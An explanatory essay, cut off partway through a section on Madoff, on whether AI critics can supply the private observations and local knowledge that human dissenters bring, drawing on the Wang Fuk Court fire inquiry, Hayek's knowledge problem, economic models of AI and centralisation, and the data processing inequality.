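# Private Observation and Local Knowledge in Dissent, and Whether AI Critics Can Supply Them

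## What does a dissenter know that an AI critic does not?

Dissent is open disagreement with a plan, claim or decision that other people have accepted or are about to accept. A dissenter may think the others have drawn the wrong conclusion from facts they all share, or may have a fact the others lack. Organisations have long appointed people to argue against their own plans, and some now give the job to a language model. An AI critic is an AI system asked to raise objections to a plan, claim or decision. AI critics can be very good at finding flaws in reasoning, but whether they can bring up a fact that only the dissenter has seen depends more on their access to information than on their intelligence.

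In an invented case, the managers of a cold-storage warehouse write a fire safety plan that looks sound. An AI critic reads it and lists ten possible weaknesses, including that one stairwell serves two floors, the plan names no deputy for the fire warden, and the evacuation times assume daylight. The seventh is that the alarm might fail, or that somebody might disable it during maintenance. When the managers meet to discuss the list, a night-shift worker says that the alarm has been switched off since March.

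### Argument and testimony

The point about the stairwell is an argument that anyone with the floor plan can check, so its merit doesn't depend on who raises it. The managers can't check the worker's statement about the alarm from the meeting room. They must either send somebody to look at the control panel or take the worker's word. Until somebody looks, it matters whether the worker was there, whether they can tell a dead alarm from a quiet one, and whether they hold a grudge.

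In item seven, the critic mentioned a disabled alarm, but only as a possibility that applies to every building with an alarm. It could have listed several hundred more possibilities of the same sort, and no manager has time to check them all. The worker reports the one that is true. The critic still deserves some credit, because item seven might prompt a manager to walk downstairs and test the panel, though the manager would then be the one making the observation.

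The worker has a private observation, a fact that one person or a few people have perceived and that is not in any record open to others. The record, for a given critic, is everything written, filed or measured that the critic can read, so its size varies between critics. When the worker speaks up, the observation becomes testimony, which is a report by someone who claims to have observed what they report.

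Philosophers often use "testimony" more broadly, for anything that people accept on somebody else's word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* says that even in this sense, testimony depends on perception or memory, while they do not depend on testimony. When David Hume wrote about how much human reasoning relies on other people's word, he referred to "the reports of eye-witnesses and spectators" (quoted in Gelfert 2018, *Testimony*). Scholars of hadith, the reported sayings and doings of the prophet Muhammad, built a discipline on the same dependence. They judged a report by every link in the chain of people who had passed it down, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science.

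Two 2026 papers disagree about whether an AI system's statements count as testimony. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) argues that people already treat them as testimony. When a model gives 1066 as the date of the Battle of Hastings, its users check the answer or look for corroboration, much as they would with a human informant. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that a model trained on text inherits the artefacts of testimonial practice, "not testimonial standing", partly because no speaker behind the words assumes responsibility for them.

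The dispute matters less in the warehouse case than it might appear. Many people have passed down the date of the battle, and a model can be excellent at passing it on. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly describes models as reliable mechanisms for transmitting information that others have already reasoned through. But nobody has yet reported the warehouse alarm, so a model has nothing to transmit.

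The same paper holds that models lack access to ground truth in two ways: they rely on samples that humans control, and they cannot evaluate evidence. Relying on samples limits what a model can access, however capable it is. The claim about evidence concerns competence and is much more open to challenge as models improve, but the case of the alarm does not depend on it.

Besides single observations, people on the spot have local knowledge and tacit knowledge. Local knowledge is knowledge of the particular circumstances of a time and place, held by those who live or work there. The phrase goes back to the economist Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). The night-shift worker's local knowledge might include which fire door sticks in damp weather and which supervisor answers the phone at 3 a.m. Tacit knowledge, a term the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi popularized,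 is skill or perception that people can use but cannot fully put into words.

### The alarms at Wang Fuk Court

Something close to the invented case happened in Hong Kong in November 2025, when a fire engulfed seven towers of Wang Fuk Court, a housing estate under renovation, and killed 168 people. An independent committee published its findings on the fire in October 2026. The shutdown of the fire alarm contributed to the death toll, according to AsiaOne's *Hong Kong's housing minister resigns after fire investigation finds inadequate oversight* (2026).

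The Standard's *Oversight failures exposed as fire safety systems found disabled for months* reports how the alarm came to be off, as the committee's counsel, Victor Dawes, explained at a hearing. The property management company, ISS, had cut the main power to the fire pumps to allow work on the water tanks, and the same switch controlled the alarm's power. Regulations limit such a suspension to 14 days, but this one lasted more than six months because a registered contractor applied for up to 16 extensions. The contractor did this for a fee and, the evidence suggested, without inspecting the site. (The South China Morning Post puts the number of shutdown notices at 85.) The government's Independent Checking Unit relied on documents. Fire officers visited several times between April and September 2025, but they assumed that the alarm worked and did not inspect the pump room. A security guard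 had reportedly warned more than once that the system was off.

An AI critic that had only the published safety rules and the renovation plan could have listed a disabled alarm as a possibility, like item seven on the warehouse list. If it had also read every one of the contractor's filings, it would probably have caught what busy officials missed, since comparing 16 extensions with a 14-day limit is simple. But The Standard reported from a later hearing that the suspension notice sent to the Fire Services Department did not include a statement that the alarm was off. The critic would have had to infer that from the wiring, which the guard did not need to do. Such an inference starts from a trace, a pattern that an unrecorded fact leaves in the record, and there are formal limits on how far it can go.

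People on site could also lack local knowledge. RTHK's *'Worker unaware fire alarms shut along with pumps'* (2026) reports that an electrician with the management company, whose job was to help the main contractor drain the tanks, told the inquiry he had not realised that cutting power to the pumps would also affect the alarms.

Knowledge did not lead to action either. On 19 November, a week before the fire, a maintenance crew found the main switches off at all eight blocks. One of its electricians, Wong Kin-wa, asked the management office for the shutdown notices, did not get them, and did not pursue the matter. "The contractor should know what it is doing, so I didn't question it," he said, in RTHK's *'Main switches at all Wang Fuk blocks were turned off'* (2026). AsiaOne reports that the committee also criticised regulators for failing to properly investigate the scaffolding nets and the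 foam boards over the windows despite multiple complaints. So part of the failure was that facts people had already reported did not get enough attention. An AI critic with access to the complaints could have helped with this by continuing to raise them.

### Four kinds of unwritten fact

A fact can be missing from what a critic reads for several reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason.

Some facts are seen but never recorded. One witness at the Hong Kong inquiry, Cheng, learned only on the day of the fire that the alarm was dead, when she asked a guard to break a glass panel to set it off. Her testimony suggested that no record existed of when the system had been switched off, according to The Standard. Giving an AI critic more files does not help when the files do not contain the fact, so somebody has to question a person who saw it. The committee looked for such people, and the Hong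 Kong government announced that anonymous submissions from "persons with relevant knowledge" would be accepted if they included specific details or supporting material such as contracts or screenshots. Investigators who cannot ask who a witness is and where they stood need something else to check.

Other facts are recorded but withheld from outsiders. Hong Kong's authorities allege that two companies and several individuals conspired to defraud the estate's owners by concealing the past litigation of the firm that later won the renovation contract. Facts can also be withheld without bad intent, as when Cheng's colleague received a shutdown document in a group chat that Cheng was not in. An AI critic needs only access to learn facts of this kind. With permission to read the chat, it would have had the document at once.

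A critic with access to the papers can still be misled, because a form can exist without anyone having looked at the thing it describes. The committee found that registered contractors and building professionals had lent their names to statutory forms for a fee and had done no substantive work. A critic with the complete set of forms would have found them in order, and each one it read might have made it more confident that the estate was safe.

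Tacit knowledge is harder to classify. Suppose a fitter at the warehouse refuses to start a refrigeration pump because it "sounds wrong", but cannot say what is wrong with the sound. The refusal is dissent and may be well founded, but it gives the managers no argument to check and hardly any report. The fitter cannot write this knowledge down, so no document will supply it, though patient questioning may bring out some of it. With a microphone on the pump and recordings of many pumps that later failed, a machine might detect the same fault, such as a worn bearing, without anyone putting the fitter's skill into words.

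Finally, some facts are unknown to everyone until somebody checks. Suppose that the managers switch the warehouse alarm back on after months of disuse. The night-shift worker knew that it was off, but knows no more than the critic about whether it still works. The worker's only advantage is being thirty metres from the test button. Most people on the Wang Fuk Court estate were in a similar position with the quality of the scaffolding nets. Peter Apps (2026) notes in *‘It could send several hundred people to their deaths’* that some of the wrapping was a paler green than the rest, was marginally cheaper, and contained no fire retardant. Anyone could see the colour, but they needed a test to know what it meant. Finding out facts like this takes a person or an instrument on the spot, and the visit has to show the site as it normally is. The committee criticised the Independent Checking Unit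 for giving contractors advance notice of its site inspections, which gives them time to tidy up.

A single fact can move from one kind to another. Until someone tries the alarm, no one knows that it fails. Once a guard discovers the failure, the guard has a private observation. If the guard emails a supervisor, the fact is in a record that outsiders cannot read. If an inquiry later publishes the email, the fact is available to any text-only critic, meaning an AI critic that has only existing text to work from, with no sensors, no internal files and no one to question. Such a critic can eventually find almost anything that people write down and release, but information about a flaw in a safety plan may be released only after a fire.

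### Where an AI critic gets its material

A language model first acquires its material through training. Developers adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts a huge collection of text well, then train it further on a much smaller set of example dialogues and on judgements about which answers are better. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Kristina Šekrst, 2026) shows how directly training can shape a model's replies. Šekrst traced models' standard denial of being conscious and found it almost absent from the large collection but common in the small set of dialogues.

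Šekrst takes two conditions, reference and causation, from the philosophy of testimony to decide when a model's statement about itself is evidence of what it describes. Roughly, the statement must be about the thing in question, and that thing must have helped cause the statement. The same test works for statements about alarms. The night-shift worker's sentence refers to one particular alarm, and the state of that alarm caused the worker to say it. Item seven on the critic's list comes from accounts people wrote years earlier about alarms in other buildings, so the critic would have written the same words even if the warehouse alarm had been in perfect order.

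After training, users can give a model documents, and developers can connect it to a search engine or to tools, which are programs it can run to read a database or take a measurement. Each addition changes what a critic could learn about the warehouse.

| Source of material | What it contains | What the critic could learn about the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | Text that developers collected before training ended | That people often disable alarms during maintenance |
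| Documents that the user supplies | The safety plan and any attachments | The alarm's specification; its shutdown, if someone attaches the notice |
| Public search | Pages open to anyone at the time of the query | The shutdown, if somebody has published it |
| Tools that read internal systems | Maintenance tickets, messages, equipment logs | The date on which the power went off, if the panel keeps a log |
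| Sensors, or people whom the critic can question | Measurements of the building; answers from staff | Whether the alarm works now; what the night shift has seen |

An AI critic with only its training text, a supplied plan and public search is still a text-only critic. The same model is no longer text-only if it is connected to internal systems, sensors and conversations with staff. A general verdict on what "AI" can know about a workplace is therefore of little use unless it specifies what the system is connected to. A far more capable text-only critic would write a better list of ten weaknesses, and might rank the alarm first instead of seventh, but it would still not know that the alarm's power was cut in March. A simple monitoring circuit on the power supply, with no AI in it, would have registered the cut immediately.

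## What did Hayek say about local knowledge, and does it still hold with AI?

Friedrich Hayek wrote *The Use of Knowledge in Society* during a long dispute about whether a government could run an economy without markets. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) traces the dispute to the economist Ludwig von Mises. Mises argued in 1920 that if nobody privately owned factories and machines, nobody would trade them, so they would have no real prices and planners could not allocate them efficiently. In the 1930s Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied that a planning board with enough information could set prices itself and direct the whole economy. Hayek answered in 1945 that no planning board could have enough information.

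### The argument of 1945

Hayek argued that nobody ever has all the facts needed to plan an economy, because they exist only as scattered and sometimes contradictory pieces in the heads of different people. If one mind knew every resource, every technique and everything that people wanted, the remaining problem would be "purely one of logic". An economist who assumes that a planner has all these facts therefore ignores the problem of how to use knowledge that is spread among many people.

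Lange went on treating it as a problem of logic. In an essay published in 1967, after his death, he dismissed the market as a pre-electronic computing device and argued that a computer could do the same work in under a second. Peter Boettke and Rosolino Candela, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Will AI Make a Planned Economy Feasible?* (2023), reply that Lange mistook a problem of knowledge for one of computation. Even with a faster computer, somebody still has to supply the numbers for the equations.

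Hayek counts any decision about how to use resources as planning, so the dispute is about who should plan. One authority could plan for everybody, or many people could each plan with what they know. Hayek thinks the choice depends on whether it is easier to get all the scattered knowledge to the authority or to give individuals the extra information they need to fit their plans together.

That depends on the kind of knowledge. Scientific knowledge consists of general rules, and Hayek admits that a panel of well-chosen experts may hold it best. Individuals hold knowledge of time and place. Somebody at a depot, for example, knows that a machine is standing idle, that spare stock is available if deliveries stop, or that a ship is about to leave half empty. Others can benefit from this knowledge only if they leave the decision to that person or make it with his or her "active coöperation". Such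 knowledge also goes out of date quickly, which is why Hayek thinks planners who expect little to change will underrate it.

Hayek's objection to having a planner collect reports from every depot is that statistics lump together things that differ in location, quality and other particulars, and a given decision may depend on those differences. A fire authority that counts warehouses with alarms will include the warehouse from the previous section, because it has an alarm. Totals also look steadier than the events behind them. If one supplier fails and another steps in the same afternoon, the monthly output figure doesn't change, so nobody reading it learns of the failure.

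General Motors ran into this problem in the 1920s. *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence* (Davidson, 2024) recounts the episode, drawing on the historian Richard Langlois. The company had standardized local information so that head office could control investment and stocks. When business turned down in 1924, head office found that it had no reliable data on sales of its own cars. The company's president, Alfred Sloan, hurriedly set up a system of dealer reports and hired an outside firm to supply figures on new registrations. Davidson treats the episode as evidence that planners inside a firm need information from an outside market, but it is also evidence that head office can fill a gap in its records once it knows about the gap.

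People on the spot have the opposite problem, since they know little about the rest of the economy. Hayek thinks prices give them most of the information they need. Suppose a tin mine closes, or somebody finds a new use for tin. Either way, the price rises, and thousands of firms use less tin without knowing why.

Later economists measured how little information this takes. Albrecht (2023), in *How Much Information Do Markets Require?*, imagines three buyers who value a good at $3, $2 and $1, and three sellers whose costs are $0, $1 and $2. At a price of $1.50, two buyers and two sellers want to trade. To check that this price balances supply and demand, an outsider needs only six messages: the price and what five of the six people will do. What the sixth will do follows from the rest, and no one has to give a reason. Albrecht reports a 1974 proof by Kenneth Mount and Stanley Reiter that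 no efficient arrangement can use less information than a competitive market, whatever computers are available.

### Knowledge that people cannot state or do not yet have

The person who knows about the half-empty ship could tell somebody. Michael Polanyi was interested in knowledge that is harder to pass on, which he summed up as "we can know more than we can tell". Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning*, which answers Brynjolfsson and Hitzig by name, gives the example of a bank manager meeting a business owner about extending a loan. She senses that something is wrong from his posture, the rhythm of his speech and small differences from earlier meetings, but she experiences these as one impression and could not list them afterwards.

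Economists in the Austrian school, which follows Mises and Hayek, later went further and argued that some knowledge does not exist until somebody makes a choice. Don Lavoie, who had also studied computer science, wrote in 1985 that markets and minds are both complex orders that nobody designed, while a computer has only the knowledge its programmer gives it. Lynne Kiesling, whom Davidson also quotes, uses the example of a can of sparkling water. Few people could say offhand what they would pay for one. They find out at an airport, where a can costs $1.99 and the drinking fountain is free, or on a hot day in Chicago after a five-mile walk, when a café is selling one for $1.49. A survey taken a week earlier could not have collected their answer, because they had not formed it. Boettke and Candela (2023), in *On the feasibility of technosocialism*, likewise argue that computation cannot replace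 the discovery that happens when firms compete.

### Deciding and objecting

Hayek was arguing about who should make a decision, not who should object to someone else's. His main remedy is to let the person with the knowledge decide, but most dissenters aren't offered that power and don't want it. The night-shift worker doesn't want to write the fire safety plan, but does want the people writing it to know that the alarm is off. Hayek's phrase "active coöperation" could include this kind of warning, but he says little about how it would work.

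Much of Hayek's argument still applies. No critic, human or machine, starts with all the relevant facts. Like Hayek's panel of experts, an AI critic knows the general rules very well but has no special knowledge of this building on this night. His point about statistics also applies to the record, since whoever fills in a form leaves out whatever the form has no place for.

Prices are much less useful to a dissenter. The night-shift worker isn't buying or selling anything, so what the worker knows about the alarm doesn't affect any price. Even if the warehouse's insurer found out and raised the premium, the managers would learn only that their insurance cost more, which could equally be because of a flood in another city. A company's share price might likewise fall because insiders who know about a faked safety test are selling, but nobody could tell from the fall that a test was faked. Hayek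 admired prices because they let users of tin do the right thing without knowing why the price changed, but a dissenter usually has to explain the cause, or nobody will know what to fix. At Wang Fuk Court, the netting without fire retardant was marginally cheaper, and a buyer could easily have thought the lower price was just a good deal.

Markets also reward people for acting on what they know, whereas dissent often hurts the people who do it. Albrecht points out that if a government asks people what a new road is worth to them and charges them accordingly, they will claim not to care about roads, and no amount of computing power will make them honest. Someone who has faked a test has a stronger motive to lie than someone trying to avoid paying for a road.

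### Headquarters and the café

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that Hayek's reasoning follows from his premises, but argue that AI is undermining the premise that local knowledge has to stay where it is. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, such as a café franchise and the managers of two of its cafés. The parties first agree on who will own the shops and ovens. Each then makes an effort that no contract can fully specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Finally, they divide the earnings by a standard formula, the Shapley value, which gives each party more if it could have earned more alone or in a smaller group. A manager who could leave the franchise and keep the ovens gets a larger share, and so has more reason to study the neighbourhood.

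An asset is alienable if one party can transfer it to another, as with a café's ovens. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig first assume, with Hayek, that a manager's knowledge of the neighbourhood is not alienable, and that the ovens are worth nothing without it. Owning the ovens then gives headquarters no extra incentive, because if it stops working with a manager, it keeps that café's ovens but lacks the knowledge to use them. Headquarters' ownership also removes the manager's option of operating without headquarters. The parties therefore jointly earn more when the managers own the assets, as long as nobody can transfer the managers' knowledge.

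Now suppose that an AI system captures what the managers know, so that headquarters can own the knowledge together with the ovens. The result then depends on two numbers. The coordination gain, λ, is how many times more an extra bit of a manager's effort is worth when headquarters runs both cafés' assets together instead of one café's alone. Local autonomy, α, is the fraction of that effort's value that a manager could realise without headquarters, from 0 to 1. Let v be what the effort adds when one manager and headquarters work with one café's assets. Under central ownership the formula gives the manager an incentive of λv/6, and under local ownership v/6 + αv/2, where the last term comes from the option of going it alone. (Both also include an equal amount for the firm as a whole.) Central ownership gives the manager the stronger incentive when

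λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters always has stronger incentives when it owns everything, so this condition is enough to make central ownership better. To meet the condition, coordination has to multiply the value by more than 1.6 if a manager alone could realise a fifth of it, and by more than 2.5 if the manager could realise half. Central ownership can also be better below the threshold if headquarters' effort is valuable enough.

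Headquarters must also be able to process the knowledge it receives. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig extend the model to N similar managers and a headquarters that can handle the assets of only K of them, and the condition becomes λ > (N/K)(1 + α(N+1)/(N−1)). With 100 cafés and local autonomy (α) of 0.2, a headquarters that can handle ten cafés needs a coordination gain (λ) of about 12, while one that can handle all 100 needs about 1.2. More capable AI raises K, which makes a great difference if headquarters already has the managers' knowledge but none if only the managers have it.

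Avi Goldfarb, in a published comment on the chapter, has "quibbles" with drawing conclusions about Hayek and socialism from this model. The model is about who should own things inside a firm, and its main relevance to dissent is its premise that AI can move knowledge away from the person who holds it.

### How much knowledge can AI transfer?

Technology companies disagree about that premise. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig open their chapter with a remark by Sam Altman of OpenAI that the industry is building "a brain for the world". In July 2026 another AI company, Thinking Machines, cited Hayek for the opposite view. It wrote that productive knowledge is "tacit, local, fleeting, and held privately by those who acquired it" (from the Wall Street Journal, quoted by DBx (2026) on the blog Cafe Hayek).

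Some of Hayek's own examples no longer hold up well. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig write that a shopkeeper might once have known more than a distant executive about surplus stock, or about one customer's loyalty to peppermint ice cream, but that executives at Walmart's headquarters can now know more than the shopkeeper because they have detailed data from the tills. AI also reads old paper records and finds patterns that no person had noticed, for instance in fraud. In all these cases, the information was already recorded, or a machine recorded it as a by-product of a sale.

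They also argue that AI can pick up know-how that workers have never put into words. Citing a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, they write that AI learns experienced workers' rules of thumb from eye-tracking data and transcripts. That study covers customer service, where a good agent may calm angry customers in writing many times a day without being able to explain how. A model trained on enough of those conversations can learn to do the same.

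Learning a skill in this way is different from learning a fact. If a supervisor told staff yesterday to stop logging complaints about a faulty heater, the same model would have no record of that instruction unless somebody had typed it. The transcripts might even be misleading, because complaints about the heater would seem to have stopped.

Cosmos Institute concedes that AI can acquire some tacit skills. Polanyi thought that no schooling in the theory of the motorcar could replace a driver's skill, and self-driving cars now have that skill. The essay replies that driving mostly involves seeing and moving, while the bank manager interprets people, and that AI falters in complicated social reasoning games. Better models can overturn that claim about capability. The essay's argument about data is more durable. Somebody decides what to record about the meeting, and may keep the transcript and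 the outcome of the loan but not the handshake or the pauses, so a model trained on the file never gets those cues. Even this limit belongs to a particular file, since the bank could install a camera and record more.

Davidson's argument also holds only in part. He argues that AI is backward-looking because it learns from existing data, and supports this with a 2023 finding that language models cannot generalise beyond their training data. Models have improved a great deal since then, and one that reads this morning's sales figures is no more backward-looking than a shopkeeper who does the same. But Davidson also says that people must make tacit knowledge explicit, which takes effort, before an AI can use it, and this is still true of anything that no instrument records.

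Zou (2025), in *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, concedes more than most defenders of Hayek. He accepts that AI substantially strengthens the case for some planning, such as logistics within a firm, but lists problems that remain, including whether people will report truthfully and whether they will game whatever the planner measures. Dapprich and Greenwood, who take the other side in *Cybersocialism and the Socialist Calculation Debate*, object that Austrian economists conclude too much from their philosophical view of the market, and argue that advances in technology have important implications for whether planning is feasible.

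Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves list several reasons to keep decisions local. People are still better at some kinds of perception, at reading faces, and at handling rare situations with little data. Signals take time to travel, so a rover on Mars has to act for itself. Laws may require a human decision, and people may simply prefer a human judge. Local decisions may also work better in turbulent periods. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect the human advantages to shrink as AI learns from fewer examples. A disabled alarm is a rare situation, and an AI that learned from fewer examples would recognise the signs of one sooner, but it would still need to receive some signs.

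Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, accepts that AI can transfer tacit knowledge and asks whether it will move towards headquarters or away from it. Headquarters has plenty of tacit knowledge, about marketing and supply chains, while a franchise manual already sets out much of what the local café does. AI could give a restaurant owner the forecasting skills of a large chain and remove the need for a headquarters. It could also help a dissenter. The night-shift worker could ask a model which regulation covers disabled alarms, how long a shutdown may last and whom to write to. The worker would then have general knowledge that once belonged to headquarters, as well as an observation that headquarters lacks.

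### Who will still go and look?

The café manager gets to know the neighbourhood because the job rewards it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that local ownership gives managers stronger incentives, and they warn that centralising control may give people less reason to develop their own knowledge and skills. They describe an early case from the 1980s, when the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell its shops when to mix dough and hand out free samples. "The manager's responsibility is to execute the plan – not to plan," said Debbi Fields, who co-founded the company. A manager who is expected only to carry out the plan has less reason to notice mistakes in it.

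Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model a similar loss across a whole society. People need both general knowledge and knowledge of their own circumstances, and the same effort produces some of each. What they learn about their own circumstances helps only them, but the general knowledge adds a little to a common stock that everybody uses. When an AI system starts giving good advice about each person's circumstances, people sensibly make less effort, and the common stock shrinks. If the advice is accurate enough and people cut back their effort sharply enough, the stock eventually falls to zero, and a more accurate AI can leave everyone worse off in the long run.

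This is a theoretical result, and *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects that it depends on how strongly effort responds to AI advice, which nobody has measured. As partial evidence, the paper cites a 25% fall in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. For dissent, the loss of effort matters even if general knowledge survives. For example, a guard who relies on a screen that shows the alarm as working has less reason to walk past the panel.

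Using AI to pool people's beliefs doesn't always help them learn. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models people who each start with one imperfect private signal about an unknown quantity, then repeatedly average their beliefs with those of the people they listen to. An AI system trains on everyone's beliefs and feeds its answer back to them. If it retrains too quickly, it mostly learns from opinions it has already shaped, and no broad range of training weights reliably improves on having no AI. Separate systems trained on people close to each topic improve learning, and replacing them with one global system makes learning worse on at least one topic.

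The basic version of that model treats the plain average of all the original signals as the ideal outcome, which makes sense if everybody is equally well informed. In the warehouse, one person has seen the panel and forty have assumed that the alarm works, so an average would give little weight to the only belief based on observation.

In an earlier Twitter thread, Daron Acemoglu had written that more computing power would not make central planning more attractive, whether the planner was the Communist Party or Google. He also questioned Hayek's tendency to equate the market with the decentralised use of knowledge. If they are separate, scattered knowledge can also reach decision-makers outside the market, through a complaint, an inspection or a public inquiry, for example, and dissent usually needs one of these routes.

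### Which unwritten facts does each case cover?

Hayek's argument is strongest for facts that somebody has seen but nobody has recorded. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig treat the transfer of knowledge as a matter of technology, and their model leaves out managers who would rather keep what they know from headquarters. But a café manager who understands the model has a reason to keep quiet, because her knowledge gives her bargaining power, and an employee who has watched a colleague fake a test may be afraid to speak. Sensors weaken Hayek's case here because they record facts without anyone having to report them.

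Brynjolfsson and Hitzig have a much stronger argument than Hayek about facts that are recorded but withheld, at least inside an organisation that owns its files. Hayek's complaint about statistics is also weaker there, because a model with access to the files can read every entry. Planners in 1945 had to work from totals because nobody could do that.

Each side is partly right about tacit knowledge. Machines have learned skills that produce recorded examples with known results, such as customer service and driving. The Austrian argument holds where nobody has recorded the cues, as with the bank manager's impression of a pause. But skill alone is not enough to make an observation. A system that can recognize a worn bearing by its sound, as the refrigeration fitter can, still needs a microphone on the right pump.

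Some unknown facts can already be checked, but others don't exist yet. A flame test would have settled whether the scaffolding nets at Wang Fuk Court would burn, without any need for a market. In Kiesling's example of the can of water, however, the preference forms in the act of choosing. Some objections form similarly. Tenants may approve a plan for shared kitchens in good faith and discover only after a month of cooking there that they hate it. An AI critic could predict this, and might well be right, but nobody has that experience to report until the tenants have moved in.

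## Can an AI work out facts that nobody wrote down?

Most events leave traces in records that people keep for other purposes, so an AI critic can sometimes infer a fact that nobody recorded. At Wang Fuk Court, for example, the wiring plan and the notice about the fire pumps would have given a critic good reason to suspect that the alarm was off. The inference works because nobody would have filed the notice if the pumps had been running as usual. But no reader, however intelligent, can tell from a text whether something happened if the text would have been exactly the same either way.

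### The data processing inequality

Information theory, the mathematical study of how much one thing reveals about another, has a precise version of this limit. Let F be the fact in question, such as whether somebody has disabled a particular alarm. Let T be all the text that the critic has to work with, including its training text, and let O be the objection that it writes. If the critic composes O from T alone, then

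I(F; O) ≤ I(F; T).

The right-hand side is the mutual information between the fact and the text, which is how much the text reduces an ideal reader's uncertainty about the fact, averaged over all possible texts. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. The left-hand side measures the same thing for someone who reads only the objection. So the objection can't contain more information about the fact than the text does, and it adds none for an ideal reader who already has the text.

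The condition "from T alone" allows the critic to reason for any length of time and to use random numbers, as language models usually do when they pick the next word, provided that the numbers are unrelated to the alarm. The critic may not ask the guard, because the guard's answer would be a new source and would raise the limit to the information in the text and the answer combined.

The inequality applies to averages, so a critic can still be right by luck. A critic that calls every alarm dead will be right about the dead ones, but its claim gives no information about which alarms are dead, because the critic says the same about the working ones.

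### A bypassed safety valve

Suppose a chemical plant has a valve that releases pressure before a tank can burst, but the valve keeps opening and interrupting production. An AI critic has learned from its reading that operators bypass such valves at about 2% of similar plants, and the managers ask it to review this plant's safety report.

The probability stays at 2% if the report would read the same whether or not the operators had bypassed the valve. It often would, because someone who breaks a safety rule has a strong reason to fill in the form as usual.

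Suppose the critic also has the production log, which shows three months without an interruption. Such a run is five times as likely with a bypass as without one. Under Bayes' rule, multiplying the earlier odds of 2 to 98 by five gives 10 to 98, a probability of about 9%. That is far from proof, but it may be enough to justify an inspection. If an inspection costs £1,000 and an undiscovered bypass does £20,000 of damage on average, inspecting is worth the money at any probability above 5%.

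Finally, a worker says there is a bypass. The probability that a worker at this plant would report a real bypass is 0.6, since some wouldn't notice it and others would be afraid to speak. A worker might also report one that didn't exist, through a mistake or a grudge, with a probability of 0.01. The report is therefore 60 times more likely if the bypass is real, and on its own it raises the probability of a bypass from 2% to about 55%.

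| What the managers have | How many times likelier if there is a bypass | Probability of a bypass |
|---|---|---|
| A safety report that would read the same either way | 1 | 2% |
| A production log with no interruptions | 5 | 9% |
| The worker's report | 60 | 55% |
| The log and the worker's report | 300 | 86% |

The last row assumes that the worker hasn't seen the log and isn't guessing from it.

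In the same example, managers who put the chance of a bypass at 2% have about 0.14 bits of uncertainty about it. Suppose an uninterrupted log turns up at half of the plants with a bypass and a tenth of those without one. The log removes 0.014 bits of that uncertainty on average, while hearing whether the worker has anything to report removes 0.053. A critic that works only from the log can't remove more than 0.014 bits on average, however intelligent it is.

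But several traces together can be stronger evidence than testimony. Three independent traces as strong as the log would raise the probability to 72%, higher than the worker's report does alone. An AI critic that can read every invoice, shift rota and maintenance ticket is much more likely to find three such traces than a manager who has only an afternoon to look.

### What real readers miss

The limit applies to an ideal reader, who immediately sees everything a text implies, but real readers miss most of it. A manager may have the production log on a shelf and never connect it to the valve, so a critic that points out the connection teaches the manager something, even though it adds no information to the record.

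Mathematics is the extreme case, because every theorem already follows from the axioms. Yet in 2026 AI systems settled famous problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades, without making any new observations. An AI critic can therefore tell people something new even if it only rearranges existing text.

In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson published an argument that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, a condition in which small blood vessels in the fingers and toes narrow too much in the cold. Nobody had proposed this before. Swanson compared 25 articles about changes that fish oil causes in the blood with 34 articles about how similar changes might relieve Raynaud's. He did not treat patients or run experiments. The two groups of researchers did not cite each other, so people who knew one half of the argument had little reason to come across the other.

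The articles made the idea plausible, but they could all have been correct even if fish oil did nothing for Raynaud's, for instance because its effect on the blood was too small to matter. Someone had to test it on patients, and researchers at Albany Medical College did so in a double-blind trial, in which neither the patients nor the people assessing them knew who was getting what. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) reports that 32 patients were randomly assigned to fish oil or an olive-oil placebo, and that the fish-oil group took 12 capsules a day. Swanson, citing an earlier report of the trial, quotes its conclusion that the supplements "may improve tolerance to cold exposure".

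An AI critic can make the same kind of discovery about a safety plan. One document might name the fluid that cleaners use on a valve, a supplier's data sheet might show that this fluid damages a certain rubber, and a third document might list that rubber as the material of the valve's seal. The critic can combine these into a serious objection that no one had written down. But Swanson's question was general, and many laboratories had written about the effects of fish oil because they are much the same in many patients. Whether someone bypassed one valve in March is a fact about one plant, and may have left traces in only a few records or none.

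### How Markopolos inferred Madoff's fraud

Bernard Madoff's fraud is a tougher test of inference because it was a particular fact that he worked hard to hide. Madoff ran a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with later investors' money. Harry Markopolos, who worked for a competing investment firm, concluded in 2000 that Madoff was committing fraud, without having met him or seen his accounts. *Testimony of Harry Markopolos* (Markopolos, 2009) describes how he reached that conclusion.

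Markopolos's employer wanted to offer the same strategy as Madoff, whose returns were famously steady. A colleague, Frank Casey, obtained a one-page marketing document from a fund that placed money with Madoff. It described the strategy and listed the monthly returns from 1993 to March 2000. Madoff supposedly bought shares in 30 to 35 large American companies, along with options that would protect him if the market fell. He supposedly paid for those options partly by selling others that limited his gains if the market rose. Markopolos had managed a slightly similar product and suspected fraud within five minutes. He reckoned the strategy would have had trouble earning anything after fees.

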